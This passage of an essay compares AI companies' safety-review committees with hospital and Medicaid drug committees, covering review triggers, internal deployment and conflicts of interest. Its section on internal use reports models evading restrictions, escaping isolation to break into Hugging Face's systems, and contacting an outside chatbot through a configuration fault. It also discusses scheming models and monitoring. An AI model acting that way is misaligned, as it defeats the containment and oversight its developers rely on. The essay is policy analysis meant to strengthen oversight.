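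Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, without the joint board's clearance. It went ahead even though OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

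Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied this account, telling *The New York Times* that the Indian tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, defending public testing in general terms in February 2023: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That may be true, but it supports a limited trial, which the joint board could have approved.

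It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. If the company advised against it, some of its staff must have known about the plan, though the directors apparently didn't. The people using Bing in India were members of the public, even if Microsoft may have regarded the test as an experiment. Hospitals have a similar problem with free samples, which a manufacturer can give to a physician without involving the pharmacy. Ciccarello and colleagues want every hospital to have rules about these samples.

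Another dispute was about what the joint board had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. The directors could have found this out much sooner if they had been able to read the joint board's decisions.

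The best-known dispute was about whether a model needed review at all. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said Altman had stated that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". TokenFeed, a news digest, adds that Murati contacted OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

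The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman gave the board incorrect information when OpenAI launched it. According to Murati, Altman's position was that the lawyers had said no review was necessary. Altman could have innocently misunderstood some legal advice, since the joint board had dealt with GPT-4 before. Murati now runs a competing company, which is a reason for some caution, but gave this account under penalty of perjury, and Kwon could contradict it.

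Whatever Altman believed, the procedure was poor. The chief executive, who wanted to release the model, was also the person who reported that it needed no review. The model apparently reached the board because one senior colleague decided to check. A company could avoid this by having someone outside the release team decide whether a case needs review and record the reasons where the committee can see them. Lawyers can say what the rules require, but the decision also depends on whether the new version can do anything dangerous that the old one couldn't, which is a largely technical question they can't answer.

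### Automated reviews at Meta

Meta changes its products so often that human reviewers struggle to keep up. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. These reviews cover features on services such as Instagram and WhatsApp, not releases under Meta's Frontier AI Framework. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, immediately receive a decision and a list of requirements from an AI system. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

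Meta wanted quicker decisions and said people would still handle new or complicated issues while the system dealt with low-risk ones. But NPR had seen internal documents suggesting that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees objected that product teams aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them largely on how quickly they launch products. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review group, telling staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual reviews.

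Exempting routine changes is reasonable, because a committee that discusses every trivial change will have little time for the serious ones. The weakness in Meta's plan is that the team that wants to launch also answers the questions that determine how much scrutiny it gets. Even an honest team may miss a risk that a specialist would recognise. Meta could find out how often this happens by having reviewers check a random sample of the changes the system has cleared. If many of them have serious problems, the system is clearing too much.

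### Models that stay inside the company

The five triggers cover internal deployment least well. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They argued that companies would use their most capable systems internally first, and might never release some of them, because a system that speeds up AI research is very valuable to a company trying to stay ahead.

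Most companies built their review procedures around public release, which leaves a gap when they use models internally. Employees may use a model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and give it access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worried mainly that a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, could help build its own successors. They also worried that a company could become extremely powerful without governments noticing. They acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used models internally.

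Under one proposal, each company would set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together these would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety rules. The company would test each advanced model for scheming before staff used it, and decide who could have access and for what purposes. It would also give selected employees and government agencies a written account of the model's capabilities and safeguards.

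It seems better to give one committee clear authority over both releases and internal use than to create a second board, unless the committee is already overloaded. A second board would need much the same experts, so it might add meetings without adding knowledge. The argument for a separate board is that internal use can start with a change of permissions, with no launch date to prompt a review, so a board that deals only with releases could easily miss it. The case for a dedicated team is stronger, because someone has to watch what happens between meetings.

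Laws may already help a little. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. That wording is still very open to dispute, and a company's lawyers would probably prefer a narrower reading that excludes internal use.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, surveyed companies on whether they had completed outside safety tests before broad internal deployment. One company said it had, another said it completed them afterward, and a third said it had completed only certain tests beforehand. The institute also asked what safety testing they required for internal deployment. One company reported no formal risk management requirements, while another said it made the same effort as for external deployment.

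OpenAI answered that question by citing its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and said it had no such models at the time. On internal safeguards, one company reported keeping records of all internal use for at least 30 days, and two reported restricting access to versions of their models without the usual refusals. None of the listed answers included checking all internal use for abnormal activity, although the institute offered that as an option. The companies were describing their own practices, and those with the weakest practices had good reason not to reply.

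OpenAI's answer is now out of date, because the company placed Astra at the Critical threshold in September 2026. A model can also cause trouble well before release, as events that summer had already shown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up, and OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behavior.

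OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. When it replayed a small number of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The episode is a good reason to start with a few users and watch them closely. It also shows that a committee can review a model properly before internal use and still miss something important.

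A more serious incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review triggered by release would not have covered it.

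OpenAI has since extended review to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

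During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Internal deployment starts when employees use a model for real work outside the isolated environment. The model may then have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether they can monitor it effectively. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. During internal use, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do and applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as for public use.

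This improves greatly on the answer OpenAI gave in the survey and includes much of what Stix and colleagues wanted, but it leaves two gaps. First, OpenAI requires a safety review between stages, but 日本時事新聞 reports only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage. If the group can choose which decisions to examine, the staff who run the earlier reviews make some of the most important ones without it. Second, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, but its part-time members can hardly follow every move from research to internal use.

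The second gap is in the research stage, where models haven't yet gone through the safety training and review that OpenAI requires for release. Research can also involve more ambitious set-ups than customers would use, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Isolation can also fail, as it did on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

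OpenAI seems to accept that reviews should begin even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this and described full safety cases as an aspiration. If it adopts such a rule, reviewers will have to judge the experiment and its containment more than the model, because no one will yet know exactly what the model can do.

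### Counting the cases that went around

A company can measure its committee's coverage by counting the releases that should have gone to review and working out what share did. It first has to write down what triggers a review, including for internal use. Someone outside the product teams then lists every new model, update, new use and expansion of access over, say, three months, and decides which met a trigger. That person should decide without knowing which ones the committee saw.

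Suppose 20 of the list's 60 entries met a trigger. The committee reviewed 15 before use began, two afterwards and three not at all. Its coverage is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The company should report the two late reviews separately, because a late review can still lead to a withdrawal but can't prevent harm that has already happened. It also needs to look at each missed case, because missing one powerful model with access to the company's source code is much more worrying than missing three small updates.

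A complete list of cases can't come from the committee's own files, which leave out those that went around it. A hospital can use its pharmacy's dispensing records. An AI company can use records from the computers that run its models, which should show who used which version and when. OpenAI already manages its research workloads through a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A similar system could block a model from running outside an isolated environment until someone had entered a review decision. Staff could override the block in an emergency, and the committee would hear about it at its next meeting.

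The 40 entries that apparently met no trigger also need checking, which a second assessor could do by reviewing a random sample. If several are risky, the triggers are too narrow and the 75% figure is too high. A count based only on OpenAI's computers could have missed Microsoft's test in India, so a company that gives a partner its model should require the partner to provide a list of its own tests and releases.

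## Conflicts of interest

The person who requests approval for a release, those who prepare the evidence and those who vote may each have a stake in the committee's decision. Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on the voters, but a biased request or summary can sway the decision before the committee meets.

Research on conflicts of interest in drug committees mostly concerns payments from manufacturers. It shows clearly that these payments are common, and fairly clearly that they are associated with requests that favour the manufacturers. The evidence on votes is more mixed, and the evidence that payments cause favourable treatment is much weaker.

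### Clinicians who ask for a drug

Between January 1989 and October 1990, 40 physicians at a university hospital asked for a drug to be added to the formulary. *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies* (Chren and Landefeld, 1994) compared them with 80 randomly selected colleagues who had made no such requests. Of the 120 physicians surveyed about their dealings with drug companies, 105 replied.

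The physicians who made requests had about five times the odds of having taken company money for research or for attending or speaking at educational events. The link was also company-specific. Physicians who had met a company's sales representatives had about 13 times the odds of requesting one of its drugs, and those who had taken its money had about 19 times the odds. The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 157.

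One innocent explanation is that some specialists are more active, so they request more drugs and meet more companies. Chren and Landefeld partly addressed this by looking at which companies' drugs the physicians requested. The odds that physicians requested a company's drugs were still about five times as high if they had met its representatives. The odds were only 1.7 times as high if the company had paid them, and the plausible range extended down to no effect.

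Even so, a survey can't show whether physicians' contact with a drug company came before or after their preference for its drug. A cardiologist who already likes a new blood thinner may seek out its maker, and a sales representative has good reason to visit physicians who are already interested.

Interviews give a better idea of how a company might influence an application. For *There are ways drug companies will get into DTC decisions*, Parker, Bennett and colleagues spoke in 2019 to 29 current or recent members of drug committees at public hospitals in New South Wales, Australia. Committee rules required senior medical staff to make the application. But some members said that company employees routinely started it or filled it in, and a sympathetic doctor then signed it. The doctor might not mention this help even when the form included a question about it.

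One pharmacist could tell when a drug company had held a dinner in town, because doctors suddenly took a renewed interest in certain drugs. This is only an anecdote, but in it the marketing came before the requests, whereas the American survey couldn't establish which came first. We can't tell from the interviews how often any of this happens. The researchers recruited partly through a group that advises drug committees and was already worried about industry influence, so the volunteers may have been unusually worried too.

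A requester can also sit on the committee. In most of the hospitals covered by *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals*, the heads of clinical departments were permanent members. A chief pharmacist said these members "were on the committee only to ask for medicines" and contributed little to the debate. They may have had no ties to manufacturers, but they wanted medicines for their own departments. The head of a product team on an AI company's release committee would have a similar interest in their own team's requests.

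At an AI company, the requester's stake is obvious, because the company built the model and wants to use or sell it. It would still help the committee to know who inside the company wants the release approved. The *COI Toolkit on Pharmaceutical and Therapeutics Committees* (2014), from the American consumer advocacy group Community Catalyst, recommends that staff disclose whether anyone from industry asked them to request a drug, even if no money changed hands. An AI company could similarly require requesters to disclose which executive is behind the request and any launch date or bonus that depends on approval.

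### Whoever prepares the evidence

A biased request can easily leave a committee with biased evidence. Some of the Australian committees had enough time and expertise to search for studies themselves, and could tell when an applicant had left out "major, major bits of evidence". Others relied on the papers the applicant sent, although Parker and colleagues found that members knew these might be incomplete. When a company had filled in the application, it had in effect supplied part of the committee's evidence.

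People who speak at committee meetings can also have conflicts of interest. In 2018, the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, and NPR examined the committees that advise Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor or disabled Americans. At one meeting in Texas, 12 people spoke in favour of brand-name antipsychotic drugs. Five worked for drug companies and one represented a patient group with significant drug company funding. At least four of the other six had ties to manufacturers, although they claimed to represent only themselves. One psychiatrist praised a drug and told the committee, "I have no financial disclosures", but had received more than $12,000 from the drug's maker over two years.

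The reporters could check this because American drug companies must tell the federal government what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the payments. Outsiders have no similar register of the shares or bonuses that AI companies give their reviewers.

Conflict-of-interest rules should probably be stricter for whoever writes the committee's summary than for the members who vote. Members can argue with each other, but they may all be relying on the same summary. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own staff write most of that document. Even an honest employee whose colleagues are waiting to launch may find it easier to accept a reassuring test result than to question it for another week.

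### Members who vote

The Center for Public Integrity matched people who served on state Medicaid drug committees between January 2016 and June 2018 with federal payment records from August 2013 to 2017. Of the 455 physician members whom the records covered, at least 283, or 62%, had received money, meals or other benefits from drug companies. At least 103 had received more than $1,000, and at least 34 had received more than $10,000. About half of all American doctors received such benefits, so the committee members were not very unusual.

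These numbers leave out research grants and all payments to pharmacists, who typically fill half the seats. But a physician counts as paid after a single free lunch, even if it was years before joining. *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Medicaid Preferred Drug List Boards* (2024), a conference abstract, cites earlier research in which four-fifths of the boards had at least one physician who had accepted payments.

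The most extreme case was a psychiatrist on Arizona's committee who had earned more than $700,000 from drug companies since 2013, mostly in connection with two schizophrenia drugs. According to the minutes, the psychiatrist missed nearly half the meetings but attended those that reviewed the two drugs. Both drugs stayed on the state's preferred list throughout. The psychiatrist denied trying to influence any decision, and a fellow member described the psychiatrist as thoughtful and measured. The committee held its final discussions in private, so an outsider can't tell whether the drugs would have made the list without the psychiatrist's involvement.

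Connecticut Public (2018) reported that Arizona's governor responded quickly with an order requiring members to take yearly training, stay out of discussions and votes where they had a conflict, and have their disclosures posted online. The order also required the state Medicaid agency to set a payment level that would disqualify someone from serving.

Much better data exist on the FDA's advisory committees, whose members vote on whether the agency should approve a drug. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members with interests in both the maker and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote in the maker's favour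 than members without ties.

Members who had served on an advisory board only for the drug's maker had about five times the odds of voting for the drug as members without ties. If 60% of members without ties supported a typical drug, about 69% of members with any exclusive tie to its maker would support it, as would about 88% of those who had served on an advisory board only for that company. A simple count of conflicted members can mislead, because a member paid by several rival companies may not favour any of them.

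Pham-Kanter's results are correlations. A company is likely to invite people who already like its products onto its advisory board, so some of the difference may have existed before the company paid them. The reason for the bias hardly matters to someone choosing committee members, because their votes lean the same way regardless. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because stopping the payments should help if they cause the bias, but not if the company picked its existing supporters.

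Other research finds less bias. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics explained votes better than conflicts did. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on another analysis, which found that conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. That finding is compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, since a few members can lean towards a company without changing the outcome.

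Cooper and Riskind also found that after Congress effectively excluded conflicted experts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. The people with industry ties may also have been the ones who knew enough to find the flaws. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that removing conflicts makes a committee stricter.

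Some ties are indirect. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding. At 11% of the meetings, the company whose drug was under review funded the group. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. The section of the FDA's disclosure form that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the page space.

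Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties affected votes, but their results are still a useful warning for AI companies. An outside expert might own no shares in a company yet work for an institute that depends on the company's grants, so a good disclosure form would also ask about the expert's employer.

### Rules that rely on members to police themselves

In 2013, Nicole Yvonne Nguyen and Lisa Bero published an analysis of the conflict policies of state Medicaid drug committees. They looked for policies from 47 states and the District of Columbia and obtained 27. Socha (2013) reports in *Conflicts of Interest and Medicaid Drug Selection Committees* that only 20 of these specifically addressed conflicts of interest. Eighteen policies required members to disclose conflicts and 14 required them to recuse themselves, but only four banned any relationships with industry. Eight named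 someone to review the disclosures, usually the chair. Connecticut told recused members not to take part in deliberations but let them stay in the room.

Nguyen and Bero concluded that a strong conflict-of-interest policy should be public, define exactly what members must disclose, apply equally to everyone, do more than require disclosure, and name someone responsible for reviewing conflicts and enforcing the rules (Medical Xpress, *Study examines Medicaid drug selection committees, potential conflicts of interest*, 2013). These criteria are sensible, but the researchers studied policy documents rather than committee decisions, so they didn't show that committees with stronger policies choose better drugs.

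Private insurers that offer Medicare drug coverage must also have drug committees. By law, at least one physician and one pharmacist on each committee must be independent of both the insurer and drug manufacturers. In *Gaps in Oversight of Conflicts of Interest in Medicare Prescription Drug Decisions* (March 2013), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined how well this requirement worked. The office surveyed 113 of the 117 committees involved in 2010.

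| What the Medicare drug committees reported | Share of committees |
|---|---|
| Their definition of a conflict left out financial interests in manufacturers | 7% |
| It left out financial interests in insurers | 52% |
| It left out employment by the organisation that runs the committee | 68% |
| Employees of that organisation were members | 88% |
| Members decided for themselves whether they had a conflict | 65% |
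| The committee relied on members to recuse themselves | 79% |

The committees had 16 members on average, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Report on Medicare COI Finds Potential for Conflict* (2013). Employees typically made up 38% of the members on committees where they served, and 97% on one committee. Sixty-three committees had no process for checking what members disclosed. About a quarter of these asked members only to sign a form stating whether they had a conflict, without giving details.

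It is hard to say how many committees obeyed the rule about two independent members. Ann Maxwell, a regional inspector general, said in an HHS OIG podcast, "We couldn't tell", because the government's data were too poor to show who the members were. The office didn't look for actual conflicts, so it found no evidence that money had changed any decision. More than a decade later, its website still listed three of its five recommendations as unimplemented. One was to check compliance with the independence rule, which the agency that runs Medicare had agreed to do.

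### Medicare's case for judging the results

According to Pink Sheet's *Regulating Formularies*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, thought the inspector general was focusing on the wrong problem. The agency argued that it reviews each insurer's formulary and can reject a bad one. If a conflicted committee chose needlessly expensive drugs, the insurer's plan would cost more and lose customers, which would hurt the insurer rather than patients. Insurers therefore already have a strong reason to police their committees, in the agency's view.

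The inspector general replied that patients don't choose insurance on price alone. They may want to keep their current doctors, and switching takes effort. According to Policy & Medicine, the agency's review mainly checks that a formulary offers a suitable range of drugs and generally doesn't examine individual ones. A committee could therefore probably favour one company's drug over a better competitor without anyone noticing.

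Still, the agency has a point, because a committee with perfect paperwork can make terrible decisions, and the results of those decisions are what affect patients. Strict conflict-of-interest rules matter less if someone competent checks the results in time.

This defence is weak for AI companies, because no regulator approves each model before release. A Medicare insurer with a biased committee might also lose customers to competitors, whereas an AI company may well gain customers by releasing a model too early. Much of any serious harm from that model falls on people who never bought anything from the company.

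The two sides also disagreed about employees acting in their employer's interests. The agency considered this normal. The inspector general agreed that it was likely but saw it as the problem, because an insurer's interests may differ from Medicare's.

### Salaries, shares and bosses

On a Medicare committee, loyalty to the insurer pushes an employee towards cheap drugs, while a manufacturer's hospitality pushes them towards its own expensive ones. These pressures can partly cancel out. A reviewer at an AI company usually has no opposing pressure, because salary, shares and promotion all come from the company that wants the release. In Pham-Kanter's terms, every employee has an exclusive tie to the sponsor. We can't use the FDA result to estimate how biased employees are, since FDA advisers don't work for the sponsor, but it gives no reason to expect employees to be neutral.

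AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of them and believes that a three-month delay would cut the share price by 2%. Recommending the delay would cost the reviewer $40,000 on paper. According to *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal*, Japan's health ministry bars anyone who has received 5 million yen (about $44,000) from a single drug company from serving on a drug committee, and members who have received 500,000 yen from one company cannot vote. Under the same rule, an AI company's reviewers would be barred because of their salaries alone.

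Shares can also encourage caution, because a disastrous release could make them worthless. But a shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth, however many people the model harms. Shares therefore give staff more reason to prevent scandals that would hurt the company than to prevent harm that others would suffer. A reviewer who plans to sell soon has even less reason to worry about long-term risks.

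Reporting lines may create stronger conflicts of interest than company shares. A reviewer's boss decides on pay rises, projects and promotions, and can use these decisions to show displeasure without mentioning the review. Whenever the boss wants a release, the reviewer has a personal reason to agree to it, even without owning shares. At OpenAI, the leaders who make release decisions also appoint the Safety Advisory Group.

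Reporting lines also matter in the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to the Financial Times report that Constantin relayed, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over the Preparedness team's work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

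OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added this reply the next day and admitted that failing to seek comment before publication was a mistake. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks, so the two accounts disagree partly about whether people spread out in this way are still a team. Their exposure to conflicts of interest depends on who decides their pay and promotion. They have some protection from executives who want a launch if the head of safety decides, as OpenAI's reply suggests, but much less if the head of a product team does. A planned stock market listing also makes everyone's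 shares easier to sell and gives the whole company a reason to avoid an embarrassing delay.

### Three dismissals

An employee's career can be a bigger stake than their shares. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports the company's position that an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

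All three deny acting outside their jobs, and Korbak and colleagues responded in their open letter. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on an agreement to keep AI models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. The letter says that this work was coordinated with board members and senior executives, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

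OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the letter says the company's IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. The researchers also deny leaking information to the press. They say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a shared board memo.

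We can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have enforced ordinary confidentiality rules, which any company with dangerous secrets needs. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But their account is detailed, and if it is wrong, OpenAI could rebut much of it with records of who approved what.

The case is directly relevant to release reviews because these people helped produce the evidence. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. In the letter, they argue that colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns and are "left guessing where the line is". This is weak evidence of how current staff feel, because it is the view of three people who had left the week before. But the worry is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because staff who don't know which conversations could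 get them fired will probably have fewer of them, including some that a review needs.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help whichever account is true. OpenAI could enforce a clear rule more fairly, and employees could follow it without keeping quiet about what it allows.

### Five remedies when everyone has a stake

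*Managing conflicts of interest in pharmacy and therapeutics committees* (Friesen, Caplan and Miller, 2020) considers five ways to limit conflicts: disclosure, recusal, exclusion, universal consideration and dual committees. All five can help a hospital, where only some people have ties to a manufacturer, but some of the five don't work at an AI company, where everyone on the staff has a conflict.

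Disclosure keeps the most expertise on a committee, because everyone stays. But Medical Xpress reported that New York's health commissioner, Nirav Shah, wrote in a commentary on Nguyen and Bero's study that burdensome requirements had discouraged well-qualified people from serving on the state's unpaid committees. Disclosure can also backfire. Community Catalyst cites research suggesting that advisers who have declared a conflict may feel freer to give biased advice, because they have warned their listeners, and may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect. Listeners may trust a colleague's advice too much because they don't want to seem rude.

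At an AI company, a disclosure form is useful if it asks about differences between committee members, such as how many shares they own, whether they plan to sell soon, whether a bonus depends on the launch, and whether they helped build the model. A form that asks only whether members own shares is useless if they all do.

Recusal removes people when the committee may need them most. Some of the Australian committee members opposed it because they would lose the views of highly regarded clinicians. One pharmacist described areas where every doctor benefited, directly or indirectly, from company money for clinical trials. One member thought a colleague would be insulted if asked to leave the room. On some committees, a declared conflict "just gets noted".

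A recused member can also influence a decision before leaving, or afterwards through colleagues who want to stay on good terms with them. Community Catalyst therefore wants recused members to leave the room and not discuss the case with the others at all. It also suggests extending recusal to competing products, since an expert paid by one company might gain if the committee rejects another company's drug.

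An AI company's release committee cannot exclude every shareholder, because no one would be left. It can still exclude the people with the strongest conflicts. The leader of the team that built the model should answer questions and then leave the room, as the cardiologist does at UCSF, and so should anyone who reports to the executive requesting the release. The committee loses little expertise if it can ask them all its technical questions first.

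Exclusion keeps people with serious conflicts off the committee. Opponents say that hospitals would run out of experts, because about half of clinical faculty at research-intensive American universities had some relationship with industry in a 2007 survey. Supporters answer that the other half had no such relationship. The University of Mississippi Medical Center bans members with conflicts, and its pharmacy director told Community Catalyst that it had no difficulty finding qualified people. This is only one hospital's account, however, and Cooper and Riskind's result suggests that exclusion can reduce a committee's expertise. A compromise is to let conflicted experts advise the committee without voting.

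A literal rule of exclusion would remove every employee of an AI company from the committee and leave only outsiders. They would be more independent but would know much less about the model, and the company would have to trust them with its secrets. Medicare's rule is a compromise that requires at least two independent members alongside the insiders. Two people can't outvote the other 14 on an average committee, but they can ask questions that employees might avoid and record an objection without risking a promotion. Medicare's experience also suggests that someone outside the company should check that these members exist and are independent.

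Universal consideration means that a committee reviews every eligible drug, whether or not anyone asks for it. This gives salespeople less influence over the agenda, but doesn't reduce bias in the evidence or the vote. It excludes no experts, but spreads their time over more cases, some of them trivial. It works just as well at an AI company as at a hospital, because an automatic trigger for review doesn't depend on anyone being neutral.

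With dual committees, one group assesses the evidence and another decides. *Understanding the decision making process of selection of medicines* describes this arrangement in South Africa's private health sector. A clinical committee of pharmacists and specialists in different diseases drafts a document, including any evidence on cost-effectiveness, and a therapeutics committee then decides whether to put the drug on the formulary. Experts with conflicts of interest can contribute what they know without controlling the result. But the people who decide know less than those who wrote the draft, and may not notice what is missing from it.

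This is probably the most promising of the five for an AI company, provided that the second committee has different interests from the first. Employees who know the model could write the technical assessment, and people without salaries or shares from the company could make the decision. They would need the power to send questions back and order further tests, or they would approve whatever the employees had written. If both committees were made up of employees who answer to the chief executive, the conflict would remain.

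Friesen and colleagues favoured having several hospitals develop a formulary together, so that a small number of suitable experts could serve them all. AI companies could likewise share a review panel. Its members shouldn't be employees of rival companies, who would gain if a release were refused and would learn their competitor's secrets. If the companies split the cost equally, none would be the panel's only source of income. Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to several companies slightly supports this idea, though FDA advisers chose their own ties, unlike the members of a shared panel.

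None of the five remedies protects reviewers from retaliation by their bosses. To do that, a company could have its board's safety committee set reviewers' pay and approve any decision to dismiss or reassign them. It could also pay reviewers only in cash while they serve, and bar them from selling shares they already own until a year or two after the releases they approve. The company would keep their expertise, and a reviewer who wanted to delay a release would have less to lose by asking.

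## The evidence a committee asks for

A committee whose members have no stake in a release can still make a bad decision if it doesn't see the right evidence or gives that evidence too little weight. Drug committees have good advice on how to avoid both mistakes, but researchers who recorded their meetings found little sign that they followed a method. AI companies have a harder job because they must predict how a model will behave before the public has used it.

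### What a drug committee should read

Ciccarello and colleagues want an independent review of the published research to guide each decision, with the strongest studies counting most. These are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. The committee should also hear about weaker evidence, such as three patients developing liver failure on a new blood thinner, even if a large trial found no such problem. Some hospitals grade the evidence so members can see whether a claim depends on a trial of thousands of patients or on one specialist's opinion.

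The committee also needs a comparison with the drugs it already has. If the new blood thinner is as safe and effective as the old one, then under the guideline the committee should compare costs, including those of giving the drug, laboratory tests and longer hospital stays. If the new drug is better but more expensive, a pharmacist can work out how much the hospital would pay for each extra unit of benefit. Hospitals don't often do this, because the calculation is complicated and needs strong data.

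A hospital can easily follow the guideline's warning about manufacturers' dossiers, because its own pharmacists can write the monograph instead. This is harder at an AI company, where the model's developer also produces nearly everything the committee reads.

### Forty-eight questions and a burden of proof

Schiff and colleagues developed their checklist at two public teaching hospitals. The team included the chairs of both drug committees, five pharmacists and a former drug sales representative. They listed the questions that came up often in the two committees' meetings and sorted them into six domains.

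Members ask what is wrong with the existing treatments and whether the new drug fixes it. To judge efficacy, they ask whether the trial patients resembled the hospital's own and whether the manufacturer designed the scale that measured the benefit. The safety questions include how many people have taken the drug and for how long, because many side effects appear only after five to ten years. Members also ask how likely clinicians are to carry out any monitoring the drug requires, which is one of the best questions because staff on a busy ward may not follow the instructions.

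The questions about misuse cover heavy advertising, lobbying by industry-funded patient groups, and conditions that are hard to diagnose. On cost, members ask whether the manufacturer might raise the price once the hospital has switched. The questions about the decision process include who supplied the information, what the committee concluded in any earlier review of the drug, and what happened when prescribers obtained it through exceptions.

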